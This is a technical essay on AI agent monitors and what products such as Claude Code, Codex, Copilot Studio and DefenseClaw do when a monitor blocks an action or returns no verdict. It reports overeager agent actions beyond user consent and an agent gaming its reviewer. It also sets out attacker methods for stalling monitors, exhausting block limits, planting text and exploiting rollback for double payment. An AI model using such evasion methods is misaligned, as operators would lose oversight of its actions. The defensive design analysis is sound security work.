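Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, studied attackers who hide real attacks among feints. Their remedy is to show the reviewer only every *m*-th alert, which gives the reviewer more time before the next interruption. Suppose that alerts arrive at random every two minutes on average and a proper review takes four minutes. Their model of arrival times then gives:

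| Alerts shown | Chance of enough time for a review | Share of all alerts properly reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 14% | 14% |
| Every second | 41% | 20% |
| Every third | 68% | 23% |
| Every fourth | 86% | 21% |
| Every fifth | 95% | 19% |

The reviewer gets through the most alerts by ignoring two out of three. Huang and Zhu also found that risk was lowest when reviewers deliberately ignored some alerts, but they used a numerical model of reviewers and did not test it on people. Their model assigns a fixed penalty to each ignored alert because it remains unresolved. With an agent, the consequences of ignoring an alert depend on whether the action behind it runs or stays blocked.

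## What do agent products and official guidance do when a monitor blocks or gives no verdict?

Vendors differ in how they handle an agent's action when the monitor gives no verdict. The programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex don't run the action being checked. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building business agents, and Cisco's DefenseClaw run it unless an operator has changed the setting.

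| Product | Default with no verdict | How an operator can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | The action doesn't run | Leave auto mode and approve actions by hand |
| Codex's Auto-review | The action doesn't run | Send approval requests to a person instead |
| Copilot Studio's external threat detection | The tool runs after one second | Choose "Block the query" in the admin settings |
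| DefenseClaw | The action runs, with a warning | Change one setting for an unreachable gateway and another for unusable answers |

Of the four, auto mode has the fullest public record, including figures for how often it is wrong.

### After a block in Claude Code

Many actions never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves reads and most edits inside the working folder. It sends the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, to a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code, changing a live system or deleting cloud files in bulk.

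When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits.

Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026 explains why a single block doesn't end the session. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If every call carried that risk independently, a session of *n* calls would have at least one false alarm with probability

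1 − 0.996ⁿ,

which is 55% for 200 calls. A product that stopped at the first block would ruin more than half of such sessions for nothing. Twenty false alarms, on the other hand, would take about 5,000 calls on average. The limits are there to catch an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want.

In practice, false alarms cluster because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's own servers will block every attempt to use them. Anthropic's configuration guide therefore advises users to list the repositories, storage and domains they trust. Users can also clear many blocks by asking for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". Even an exact request doesn't override the built-in rule against sending sensitive data to outside destinations.

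### When nobody is there to ask

People increasingly leave agents running unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving-vehicle company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work in the morning. An agent that pauses for approval at 11 p.m. can sit idle until morning.

Claude Code also has a non-interactive mode, in which it normally can't fall back to prompting the user. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks. Under the current rules, Anthropic says, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

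This change makes sabotage harder, since an attacker could previously have ended an overnight job by triggering the monitor three times. But it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts. In Anthropic's March tests, the monitor missed 5.7% of attempts to send data out. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *k* got through would be 1 − 0.943ᵏ, or 16% for three attempts and 69% for 20. The real figures are probably lower because a monitor that catches one attempt will often catch the next, although an agent that can try all night has time to vary its approach.

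### When the classifier gives no verdict

In many sessions, Claude Code now asks Anthropic's server to check actions as part of the same requests that produce the agent's next steps. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code goes back to sending its own requests to the classifier. If the server reviews the session but returns no verdict on an action, which can happen when the check times out, the response breaks off early or the result is unreadable, Claude Code denies that action.

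According to Anthropic's error guide, Claude Code stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. In an unattended run, this ends the run with an error. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each action but never stopped. Someone who can prevent the server's check from returning a verdict can therefore still end an overnight job, although someone who can only trigger blocks no longer can.

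Failing closed adds less disruption here than it did for browsers checking certificates, which could still load a page while the certificate authority was down. Claude Code can't act without a model, and in this case the same request supplies both the agent's next step and the check. Many faults that remove the check will also stop the agent, so letting actions through unchecked would often prevent little disruption.

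Claude Code also gets no verdict when a separate safety filter blocks its request to the classifier because of something in the conversation. Retrying doesn't help, since the same content triggers the filter again. Claude Code denies the action but tells the agent that this isn't a judgement about the action's safety, and the denial doesn't count towards the limits of three and 20. The user can approve actions by hand or start a new conversation.

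The refusal text in the Shai-Hulud malware worked by triggering filters of this kind. An attacker who got similar text into the classifier's input could block every action it checks for the rest of the conversation. Until version 2.1.225, Claude Code reported these refusals as ordinary blocks, so users would have looked for a danger that wasn't there.

These denials also don't appear in the list where users review and retry blocked actions, though a line in the session shows that the action didn't run. An operator who watches only that list could miss an attack that stops the classifier from returning a verdict.

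One of Claude Code's checks fails open. When the agent delegates work to a helper agent, the classifier reviews the helper's actions before the main agent reads the helper's report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. This seems reasonable, because a report does nothing by itself and the main agent's later actions still go through the usual checks.

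### What can a hostile page reach?

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's commands and CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that a project can supply. It leaves out tool results, such as the text of web pages and files, so text on a hostile page can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic's documentation and engineering post both describe the design this way, although Zhou and colleagues describe it differently.

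Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to approve something it should block. As a result, the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

Anthropic promises to omit tool results only from the requests that Claude Code itself sends. The server that reviews actions already receives the pages and files because the agent's model has to read them, so operators shouldn't assume that the server's check is equally shielded from planted text.

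A page can trigger even a shielded classifier indirectly, by persuading the agent to propose an action the classifier will block. For example, the default block list includes downloading a script and running it immediately, which is how many legitimate software projects tell users to install them. A saboteur could put similar instructions in a project's README so that the agent triggers a block when it tries to follow them.

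An attacker could also trigger blocks through CLAUDE.md. A line such as "never force push" steers both the agent and the classifier, so someone who slipped a restriction into a shared project's CLAUDE.md could cause blocks for everyone working on it. Claude Code ignores auto-mode rules in a project's own settings files, which keeps a malicious project from adding exceptions there, but the project can still add restrictions through CLAUDE.md.

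### How often is the monitor wrong?

The classifier in the March tests worked in two stages. First, a fast filter, prompted to err on the side of blocking, gave a yes or no without written reasoning. If it flagged an action, the same model reviewed the action again and reasoned before deciding.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
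| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Test set | 10,000 real calls | 52 real actions | 1,000 synthetic attempts |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user allowed, such as deleting remote copies of files when the user meant local ones. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

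The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the model behind the classifier since March, so these figures don't exactly describe the current version.

In August 2026, Anthropic published more results, from a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The monitor missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

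Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test 72 hidden-instruction attacks, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks off, so nearly all of that result comes from the models' own resistance. The monitor made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI released a newer version of its monitor shortly before these results came out.

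Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests and had a product to promote. It measured false-alarm rates on employees' everyday tool calls, not on deliberate attempts to trigger the monitor. None of the published figures measures how often an attacker could make auto mode block harmless work, or how long a poisoned project could keep the monitor from returning a verdict.

Vorwerck reports that at Gusto, a customer, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but the figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from false alarms.

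### When the decision goes back to a person

After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back to the user, and Anthropic's own research gives reason to doubt how much protection that adds. For that research, a vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

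Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's monitor blocked it in 937 (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the monitor had allowed, so adding their judgement to the monitor's would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

For the fallback, it matters more that the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the monitor blocked, or 85%. If a hijacked agent proposes the same harmful command three times and the monitor blocks it each time, Claude Code then puts the decision to the user. If that user behaves like the testers, the command will probably run, and a limit meant to stop a persistent agent will have helped it.

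Real users might do better than the testers, who had seen a stream of routine prompts and had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. An auto-mode user sees few prompts and has just seen notices that the classifier blocked something. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so the kind of request seems to affect how closely they look.

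A saboteur who repeatedly forces auto mode to ask the user would reduce that extra attention, because people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the monitor would have blocked in the same sessions, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this comparison. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that the rate is low, but it was measured on different commands with an earlier classifier.

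Anthropic's records of actual use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, though, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Careful human review may still be useful, and Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The study measured people clicking through prompts, and reviewers will do the same when a monitor falls back to human approval unless the operator gives them time and independent information.

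### Codex keeps its monitor in the loop

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Work inside the sandbox needs no approval. By default, a person approves requests to go beyond it, but users can have a second agent, Auto-review, do this instead.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that an action doesn't run if Codex can't prepare the request for that review, run the review or read the answer. A timeout also blocks the action, but Codex reports it separately. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex tells the agent a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. An agent that mistook a timeout for a refusal might abandon a good approach.

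Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI does this to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer. The moving window suits long jobs better than a fixed total because old false alarms drop out of the count. But a saboteur who can force three denials in a row can still stop the work.

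A user can then approve one denied action for one retry. The retry goes back through Auto-review, which takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code's fallback, by contrast, the user's approval is final. An inattentive "yes" therefore does less damage under Auto-review, but the user is stuck if the reviewer wrongly denies an action and the policy doesn't allow an override.

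OpenAI built Auto-review, much as Anthropic built auto mode, because frequent prompts were leading users to turn off protection, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

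OpenAI reported in April 2026 that, on synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included deletions and tampering, although the researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. Like Anthropic's figures, these don't cover cases where an attacker deliberately triggers the monitor.

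Auto-review typically sees tool outputs. This gives it evidence that Claude Code's classifier requests lack, but also exposes it to text from hostile pages. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead it into approving a command. Text that can do this might also make it refuse a command, or delay it until it times out.

### Products that let the action through

Copilot Studio lets a company connect its own monitor, which Microsoft calls external threat detection. Before each tool call, the agent sends the monitor the proposed action, recent messages and earlier tool outputs. If the monitor blocks the call, the agent stops and tells the user their message is blocked. If no decision arrives within one second, the tool runs by default. Administrators can choose to block the call instead, "to further reduce risk". Microsoft's setup instructions give no reason for the default.

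Microsoft's guide tells developers to answer within one second and warns that the agent will treat a late reply as "allow". Steps in the web-shop experiment averaged 1.3 seconds even on the clean site, so a monitor of that kind could miss the deadline without any attack. A company might then believe that the monitor was protecting its agents when many calls had run before it finished reading.

Copilot Studio does have built-in defences against hidden instructions, so a late verdict from the external monitor doesn't leave the agent completely unprotected.

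Cisco's DefenseClaw lets actions through by default when its gateway is unreachable. Cisco considers a short gap in monitoring better than disabling a developer's tool because a background program is restarting. Organisations that would rather stop the agent can set the environment variable DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY.

A second setting covers replies that DefenseClaw can't use. Cisco recommends allowing the action by default and logging the failure, though it acknowledges that blocking would make a misconfiguration impossible to ignore. The third setting overrides the second for a single terminal session, which is useful during an investigation.

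Cisco recommends the following combinations:

| Deployment | Unusable reply | Gateway unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop, automated build or ordinary live system | Allow | Allow |
| Strict live system serving one customer | Block | Allow |
| Regulated system serving several customers | Block | Block |

The setting in the second row would stop an attacker who can corrupt the gateway's replies but not one who can take the gateway down. The recommendation for automated builds is also questionable. Build agents often hold passwords for publishing software and read code from outsiders, which makes them attractive targets for attackers who can plant text in that code. Cisco's reasoning makes sense for restarts and configuration mistakes, which are the failures it addresses.

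DefenseClaw also keeps an old setting, "fail_mode", which defaults to "closed" but doesn't affect what happens when a check fails. Cisco warns about this in the documentation, but an administrator who hadn't read the warning could easily conclude from the configuration file that the agent fails closed.

Other gateways leave more of the choice to the operator. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for the AISIX AI Gateway, describes a setting that controls what happens when a check can't finish, though the gateway overrides it in some cases. For example, if the gateway is holding back a streamed answer for inspection and ends up with nothing it can scan, it rejects the answer even when the operator has chosen to fail open.

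AISIX also lets an operator limit the check to messages since the model's last reply. This addresses the kind of lasting stoppage that Anthropic's test string caused, in which one old message in a resent conversation blocks every later request, but only if the model has already replied to that message. If a newly read page triggers the check, the model can't reply, so the page stays in the current turn and the agent's software has to remove it before trying again.

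### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, and so that they halt in a safe state. The Act leaves providers to determine which state is safe, which is hard when an agent is halfway through moving a database. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

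Article 15 requires resilience to faults and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. It also requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Deliberately triggering a monitor arguably fits that description, but the article doesn't mention it or specify what a system should do when its monitor stops returning verdicts.

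NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) says that AI systems should be able to fail safely and that organisations need a way to disengage or deactivate them. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, is more directly relevant because it includes availability attacks, in which planted text makes a model perform time-consuming tasks or prevents it from using some of its abilities. However, the taxonomy describes these attacks as aimed at the model doing the work, not at a separate monitor.

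OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of ten main risks for language-model applications. It recommends time limits and graceful degradation, which means keeping some functions running when a system is overloaded. A separate OWASP guide from the same year, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, lists overwhelming human reviewers as a distinct threat. An attacker could carry out this threat by repeatedly triggering the monitor until reviewers stop paying attention.

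National cyber agencies have concentrated on limiting what an AI system can do. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partner agencies, advises developers to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger, using fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. For example, a payment system could refuse to pay unknown recipients whether the monitor blocked, approved or gave no verdict. But none of these documents gives operators a rule for setting the monitor's own default when an outsider can make the monitor fail.

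## Which designs avoid choosing between allowing everything and stopping everything?

A single fail-open or fail-closed switch gives every action the same default, whether the agent is reading a web page or paying an invoice. Operators can instead set different defaults for different actions, limit what an unchecked action can do, or prevent one page from disabling the monitor for everyone. Each of the eight designs below has a weakness attackers could exploit, but combining it with another design can often reduce that weakness.

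### Let reads continue and make irreversible actions wait

One design lets the agent keep reading when the monitor gives no verdict, but makes it wait before doing anything it can't undo. The break-even formula supports this split, because an unchecked read usually does little harm and an unchecked payment may do a lot. A thief who stalls the monitor can't get a payment through, and the agent still makes some progress.

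Someone has to decide which actions can wait, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0, for calls that change nothing, to R4, for calls that nobody can undo. R4 includes sending information to outsiders and using any tool the system doesn't recognise. A change is exactly reversible only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent's side can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

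Researchers replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see where different policies would have stopped to ask for approval. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that lets reads run and pauses writes would have paused 18 of those actions. The other 11 depended on web requests, which look like reads but can carry data out of the company. The researchers' guard asks for approval of web requests once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have paused all 29 actions. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. Twenty-nine cases from one model can't show how well the guard would handle new attacks, but the 11 misses are a good reason not to treat web requests as harmless.

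Saboteurs can still do a lot of damage. Only 119 of the harmless runs succeeded without reaching a point where the guard would request a response. Some of the others failed for unrelated reasons, but many would have stopped partway if nobody had responded.

Operators also shouldn't rely on a tool's description of itself. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels with the tools' published hints and found that they differed for 118 of 481 tools. In 20 cases, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the draft labels required. The draft labels are uncertain too, since one author reviewed 148 tools with AI help, agreed with the labels for only 75 and gave 67 a stricter class. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that works out how hard a tool's actions are to undo from what the tool can touch. A tool may declare its actions harder to undo than that, but the system refuses to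 start if it declares them easier. This blocks an attacker who publishes a destructive tool labelled "read-only", as long as the system has a correct list of what the tool can touch.

### Keep working on a draft

An agent can also keep working but postpone any step that has outside effects. The purchasing agent could compare prices, fill a basket and write up the order, but leave the payment for later. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a buffer that holds reversible changes in memory, then either commits them after an audit or discards them. Emails, public posts and deletions on other companies' servers need separate approval.

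Reviewing only the actions that leave the sandbox can keep most of an agent's work going. In OpenAI's sample, a stalled reviewer would have held up only about 7% of actions, because the rest stayed inside the sandbox. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

The risk now comes when someone releases the drafts. If a stall leaves 50 orders waiting and the office manager approves them all with one click, a planted gift-card order goes out with the rest. Drafts also go stale when prices change or stock sells out, so a saboteur may only need to wait. Some drafts do affect other people. If a shop reserves the items in each basket, an attacker who stalls many purchasing agents at the checkout could tie up a rival's inventory.

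### Fixed limits

Spending caps and permission rules don't depend on the monitor's verdict, so an attacker can't switch them off by stalling the monitor. Anthropic says that Claude Code's deny rules block matching actions in every mode, including bypass mode. It recommends a deny rule over an instruction such as "don't push" in the conversation, because the classifier's input can lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long history. Claude Code also has a mode that runs only reads and actions the user approved in advance, and blocks everything else instead of asking and waiting for an answer.

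Research systems such as CaMeL extend such rules to data. CaMeL uses the user's request to determine how information may flow between tools, then tracks where each value came from. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, it solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to planted instructions. Strict rules therefore leave much of an agent's usefulness intact, but a rule based on a value's source won't detect that a trusted supplier has doubled its price.

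If each agent has a cap on what it can spend without a verdict from the monitor, a thief can take at most that cap times the number of agents the thief can reach. With 100 agents and a cap of $300 a week, one popular page could cost the firm $30,000. The firm could reduce this loss by adding a shared cap of $2,000 on payments without a verdict. A saboteur could use up the shared cap with seven junk orders, but payments the monitor has approved would still go through. If the shared cap covered all spending, those seven orders would stop every agent from buying.

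Rules that match text also have gaps. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code's Code Mode, where the agent writes programs that call its tools, shell commands can take forms the rules don't match.

### Monitors that read different things

As the plant formulas showed, voting helps only when the voters don't fail together. Zhou and colleagues give an example from ShieldAgent, which runs three checks on each desktop action: whether it targets something really on the screen, follows the safety policy, and would leave the computer in a safe state. All three checks receive the same screen contents, so an attacker who plants text once reaches all of them and can use it to slow each one down.

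Giving monitors different inputs, as ConfGuard does with its two checks, is more promising against this attack than giving them different models. Different models aren't enough, since the same planted text slowed several of them. For the purchasing agent, one monitor could read the shop's page while another reads only the user's request and the payee, amount and delivery address in the payment system.

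The firm then has to choose how to combine the two monitors' results. It could block an order from a known supplier only if both monitors flag it. A planted review then can't stop the order by itself, because the second monitor never sees the review. But a thief who has taken over the supplier's account can get an order through by making it look ordinary enough to pass the second monitor, even if the first flags it. For a new supplier, the firm might block an order if either monitor flags it, which catches more fraud but makes it easier for established suppliers to sabotage new ones with planted reviews.

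### Separate quotas and a limit that ends the work

A stalled check should cost only the agent that caused it, but in Zhou and colleagues' shared-monitor test it held up the other agents too. Suppose that the monitor instead serves *m* agents in turn and abandons each check after *c* seconds. An agent then waits at most about

(*m* − 1)*c*

for its turn. With four agents and a 30-second limit, that is 90 seconds if the other three are all stalled, and little more than 30 if only one is. The harmless agents in the test waited around two minutes.

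Each agent also needs a limit on its total monitor time, because an attacker could otherwise replace one long check with many short ones. With a limit of five minutes per hour, an agent could have ten checks stall for 30 seconds each before it had to switch to drafts.

Two attacks remain. In one layout that Zhou and colleagues tested, an agent that collected information passed the same document to three specialists, which triggered three separate checks. An attacker could use up three allowances with one document, so operators should also count monitor time against the page the document came from. If a popular page stalls 100 agents at once, each can use its full five minutes, which adds up to more than eight hours of checking every hour. The operator then either pays for at least nine copies of the monitor or lets the queue grow, and the agents that read the page get no verdict either way.

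### Remove the page and try again

If a planted review caused a block or a stall, the agent may be able to finish its task without that review. The software can set aside the new content and repeat the check. If one of 16 pages is responsible, the software can find it in four rounds by ruling out half of the remaining pages each time. An attacker can defeat this search by spreading the trigger over several pages, none of which causes a block or a stall alone.

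A careless retry can also help an attacker. Suppose hidden text on a page has led the agent to order a gift card, and the monitor blocks the payment. If the software deletes the page but keeps the order, the harmful action remains without the evidence of where it came from. The agent therefore has to plan again from the user's original request.

A rollback also has to remove the page from the agent's context and memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* advises removing the abandoned steps from both the working context and the session history, or marking them so that they can't load again. The rollback must also discard unfinished writes to long-term memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent and its environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. This memory helps the agent avoid repeating a mistake, but if the agent writes it, planted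 text could survive in it.

A summary is not a safe substitute for the page either. Zhou and colleagues found that agents passing content along removed security terms and instructions but kept tables, headings, dates and amounts. When one agent turned the planted text into tables, the monitor's reasoning grew from 135 to 20,425 characters.

Quarantine should make both forced trips and stalls less effective, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure against an attacker. It also lets attackers hide information. For example, someone who puts trigger text next to an honest warning about a fraudulent seller could get the warning removed before the agent considers it.

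### Limit the escalations and watch the trip rate

On 20 December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis asked for human help at once after a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

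Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail around noon, and the requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. Because the cars wait for an answer, some stayed stopped at intersections. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including stops for ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

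City records show a more serious disruption. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo's filing mentioned two. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said the surge had delayed both remote assistance and the emergency hotline.

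Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. An alert at 5 p.m. might have brought the suspension forward by most of an hour. It wouldn't have freed the cars already waiting, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

An agent operator can set a similar alarm. Suppose a fleet averages four monitor trips an hour, at random times. It would then have 12 or more in about one hour in 1,100, or roughly once every six weeks, so an alarm set at 12 would rarely sound by accident. False alarms from a real monitor tend to cluster, so the operator would need to adjust the threshold using its own records. A patient saboteur could still avoid the alarm by keeping the total at 11 an hour.

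The operator can also group cases by the page that caused them and limit how many reach a reviewer each hour. With grouping, one planted review that triggers 100 monitors produces one case instead of 100. Actions above the limit still need a default, and leaving them as drafts is safer than approving them.

Waymo marks blackouts so that its cars send fewer requests, but agent operators would find this harder to copy. Waymo can confirm a power cut from other sources. An agent operator who relaxes the monitor during a flood of alarms, without independent evidence of the cause, may be doing what the attacker wants.

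### Define a safe state and allow the clean-up

Waymo's cars also show that "stop and wait" can be a poor safe state. In July 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) watched members stop three cars in one evening, two of them in the middle of a street. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an eyewitness report from NPR, describes a car that switched on flashing lights and stopped moving. The activists expected it to stay there until somebody removed the cone.

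Activists forced self-driving cars to stop using traffic cones, which took no technical skill. According to Mission Local, the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency. Waymo said the group misunderstood how its cars work, but neither Waymo nor Cruise answered NPR's questions about why cones disabled them. The activists stopped about ten cars on their best night and said company staff could arrive within ten minutes. They avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection, but a less considerate attacker could have targeted them.

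According to SFMTA, an ambulance on its way to a call during the power cut met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Agents that wait for each other's locks have the same problem. A waiting car also doesn't stay safe forever. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymos ran out of battery in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours.

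Continuing to drive can also be wrong. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a November 2026 recall over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. California had already banned the cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock.

An agent usually reaches a safe state by finishing or undoing a group of related steps. The operator can approve the necessary clean-up before the agent reads anything hostile, and restrict it to things the agent created. For example, Anthropic's classifier lets Claude Code delete the exact jobs it started in the same session. The operator could let the purchasing agent empty its own basket but not cancel somebody else's order.

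Undoing steps automatically is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. *POLAR* (2026) describes two approaches. When SagaLLM builds a workflow, it plans an action to undo each step, such as a refund for a payment, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each group of changes and has a separate agent revert those changes.

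Restoring a saved state can damage work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an earlier copy of a file erased someone else's later edits. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits had to wait for another decision.

A thief can also exploit rollback. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then calls a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank can't recognise the duplicate, so Bob gets $1,000. In a simulation, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none of ten runs without a restore.

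A used single-use approval can come back in the same way. Zheng and colleagues reused one in both attempts when the server checked only its signature, but a server that recorded used approvals rejected it. They propose logging every irreversible action and checking new requests against the log after a restore, though they hadn't yet built this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another study that demonstrated double payment, so the problem isn't limited to one test. For purchases, a simpler safeguard is for the payment system to create the reference number from the purchase request, so that a second attempt carries the same number.

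### A policy for the purchasing agent

A short policy can combine these designs. Suppose the firm has 100 purchasing agents and abandons any monitor check that takes longer than 30 seconds. A "known supplier" is one the firm has paid before at the same account.

| Action | If the monitor blocks it | If there is no verdict | Limits that always apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browse | Set the page aside and continue | Continue | Approved sites only; no company data in web requests |
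| Fill basket | Set the page aside and start again once from the user's request | Continue, as a draft | One basket per request; it expires after a day |
| Pay | Start again once without the page, then ask a person | Known supplier: pay. Anyone else: keep a draft and ask a person | Delivery to the office; one payment reference per request; without a verdict, at most $300 per agent and $2,000 in total each week |
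| Cancel | Ask a person | The agent's own unpaid basket: cancel. A paid order: wait | Confirm the replacement before cancelling the original |

In the earlier example, the agent cancelled a late order and was blocked before it could place the replacement, so the firm had neither. The last limit reverses these steps, so a block between them leaves the firm with two orders, one of which it may be able to return.

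Reviewers see the order record but not the shop's page. They receive at most ten cases an hour, grouped by page, and unanswered cases stay as drafts. If the monitor trips twelve times in an hour, an alarm goes off.

Suppose a shop deliberately triggers the monitor by planting alarming phrases in a review on a rival's page, and the monitor blocks the payment. The agent sets the page aside and starts again. If the rival also publishes its prices in a separate data feed, the agent can still buy from it. If not, the agent will probably choose another shop. The firm still gets its toner almost on time, but the rival loses the sale. The policy therefore protects the agent's owner much better than it protects the shop under attack.

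Suppose a thief plants an instruction to buy a gift card, along with text that stalls the monitor. The firm doesn't know the card's seller, so the payment stays in draft. A thief who controls a known supplier could instead inflate an order for goods that are actually delivered to the office, collecting up to $300 from each agent but no more than $2,000 a week from the whole firm. A saboteur can delay purchases from new suppliers and, after using up the $2,000, purchases from known suppliers that have no verdict from the monitor.

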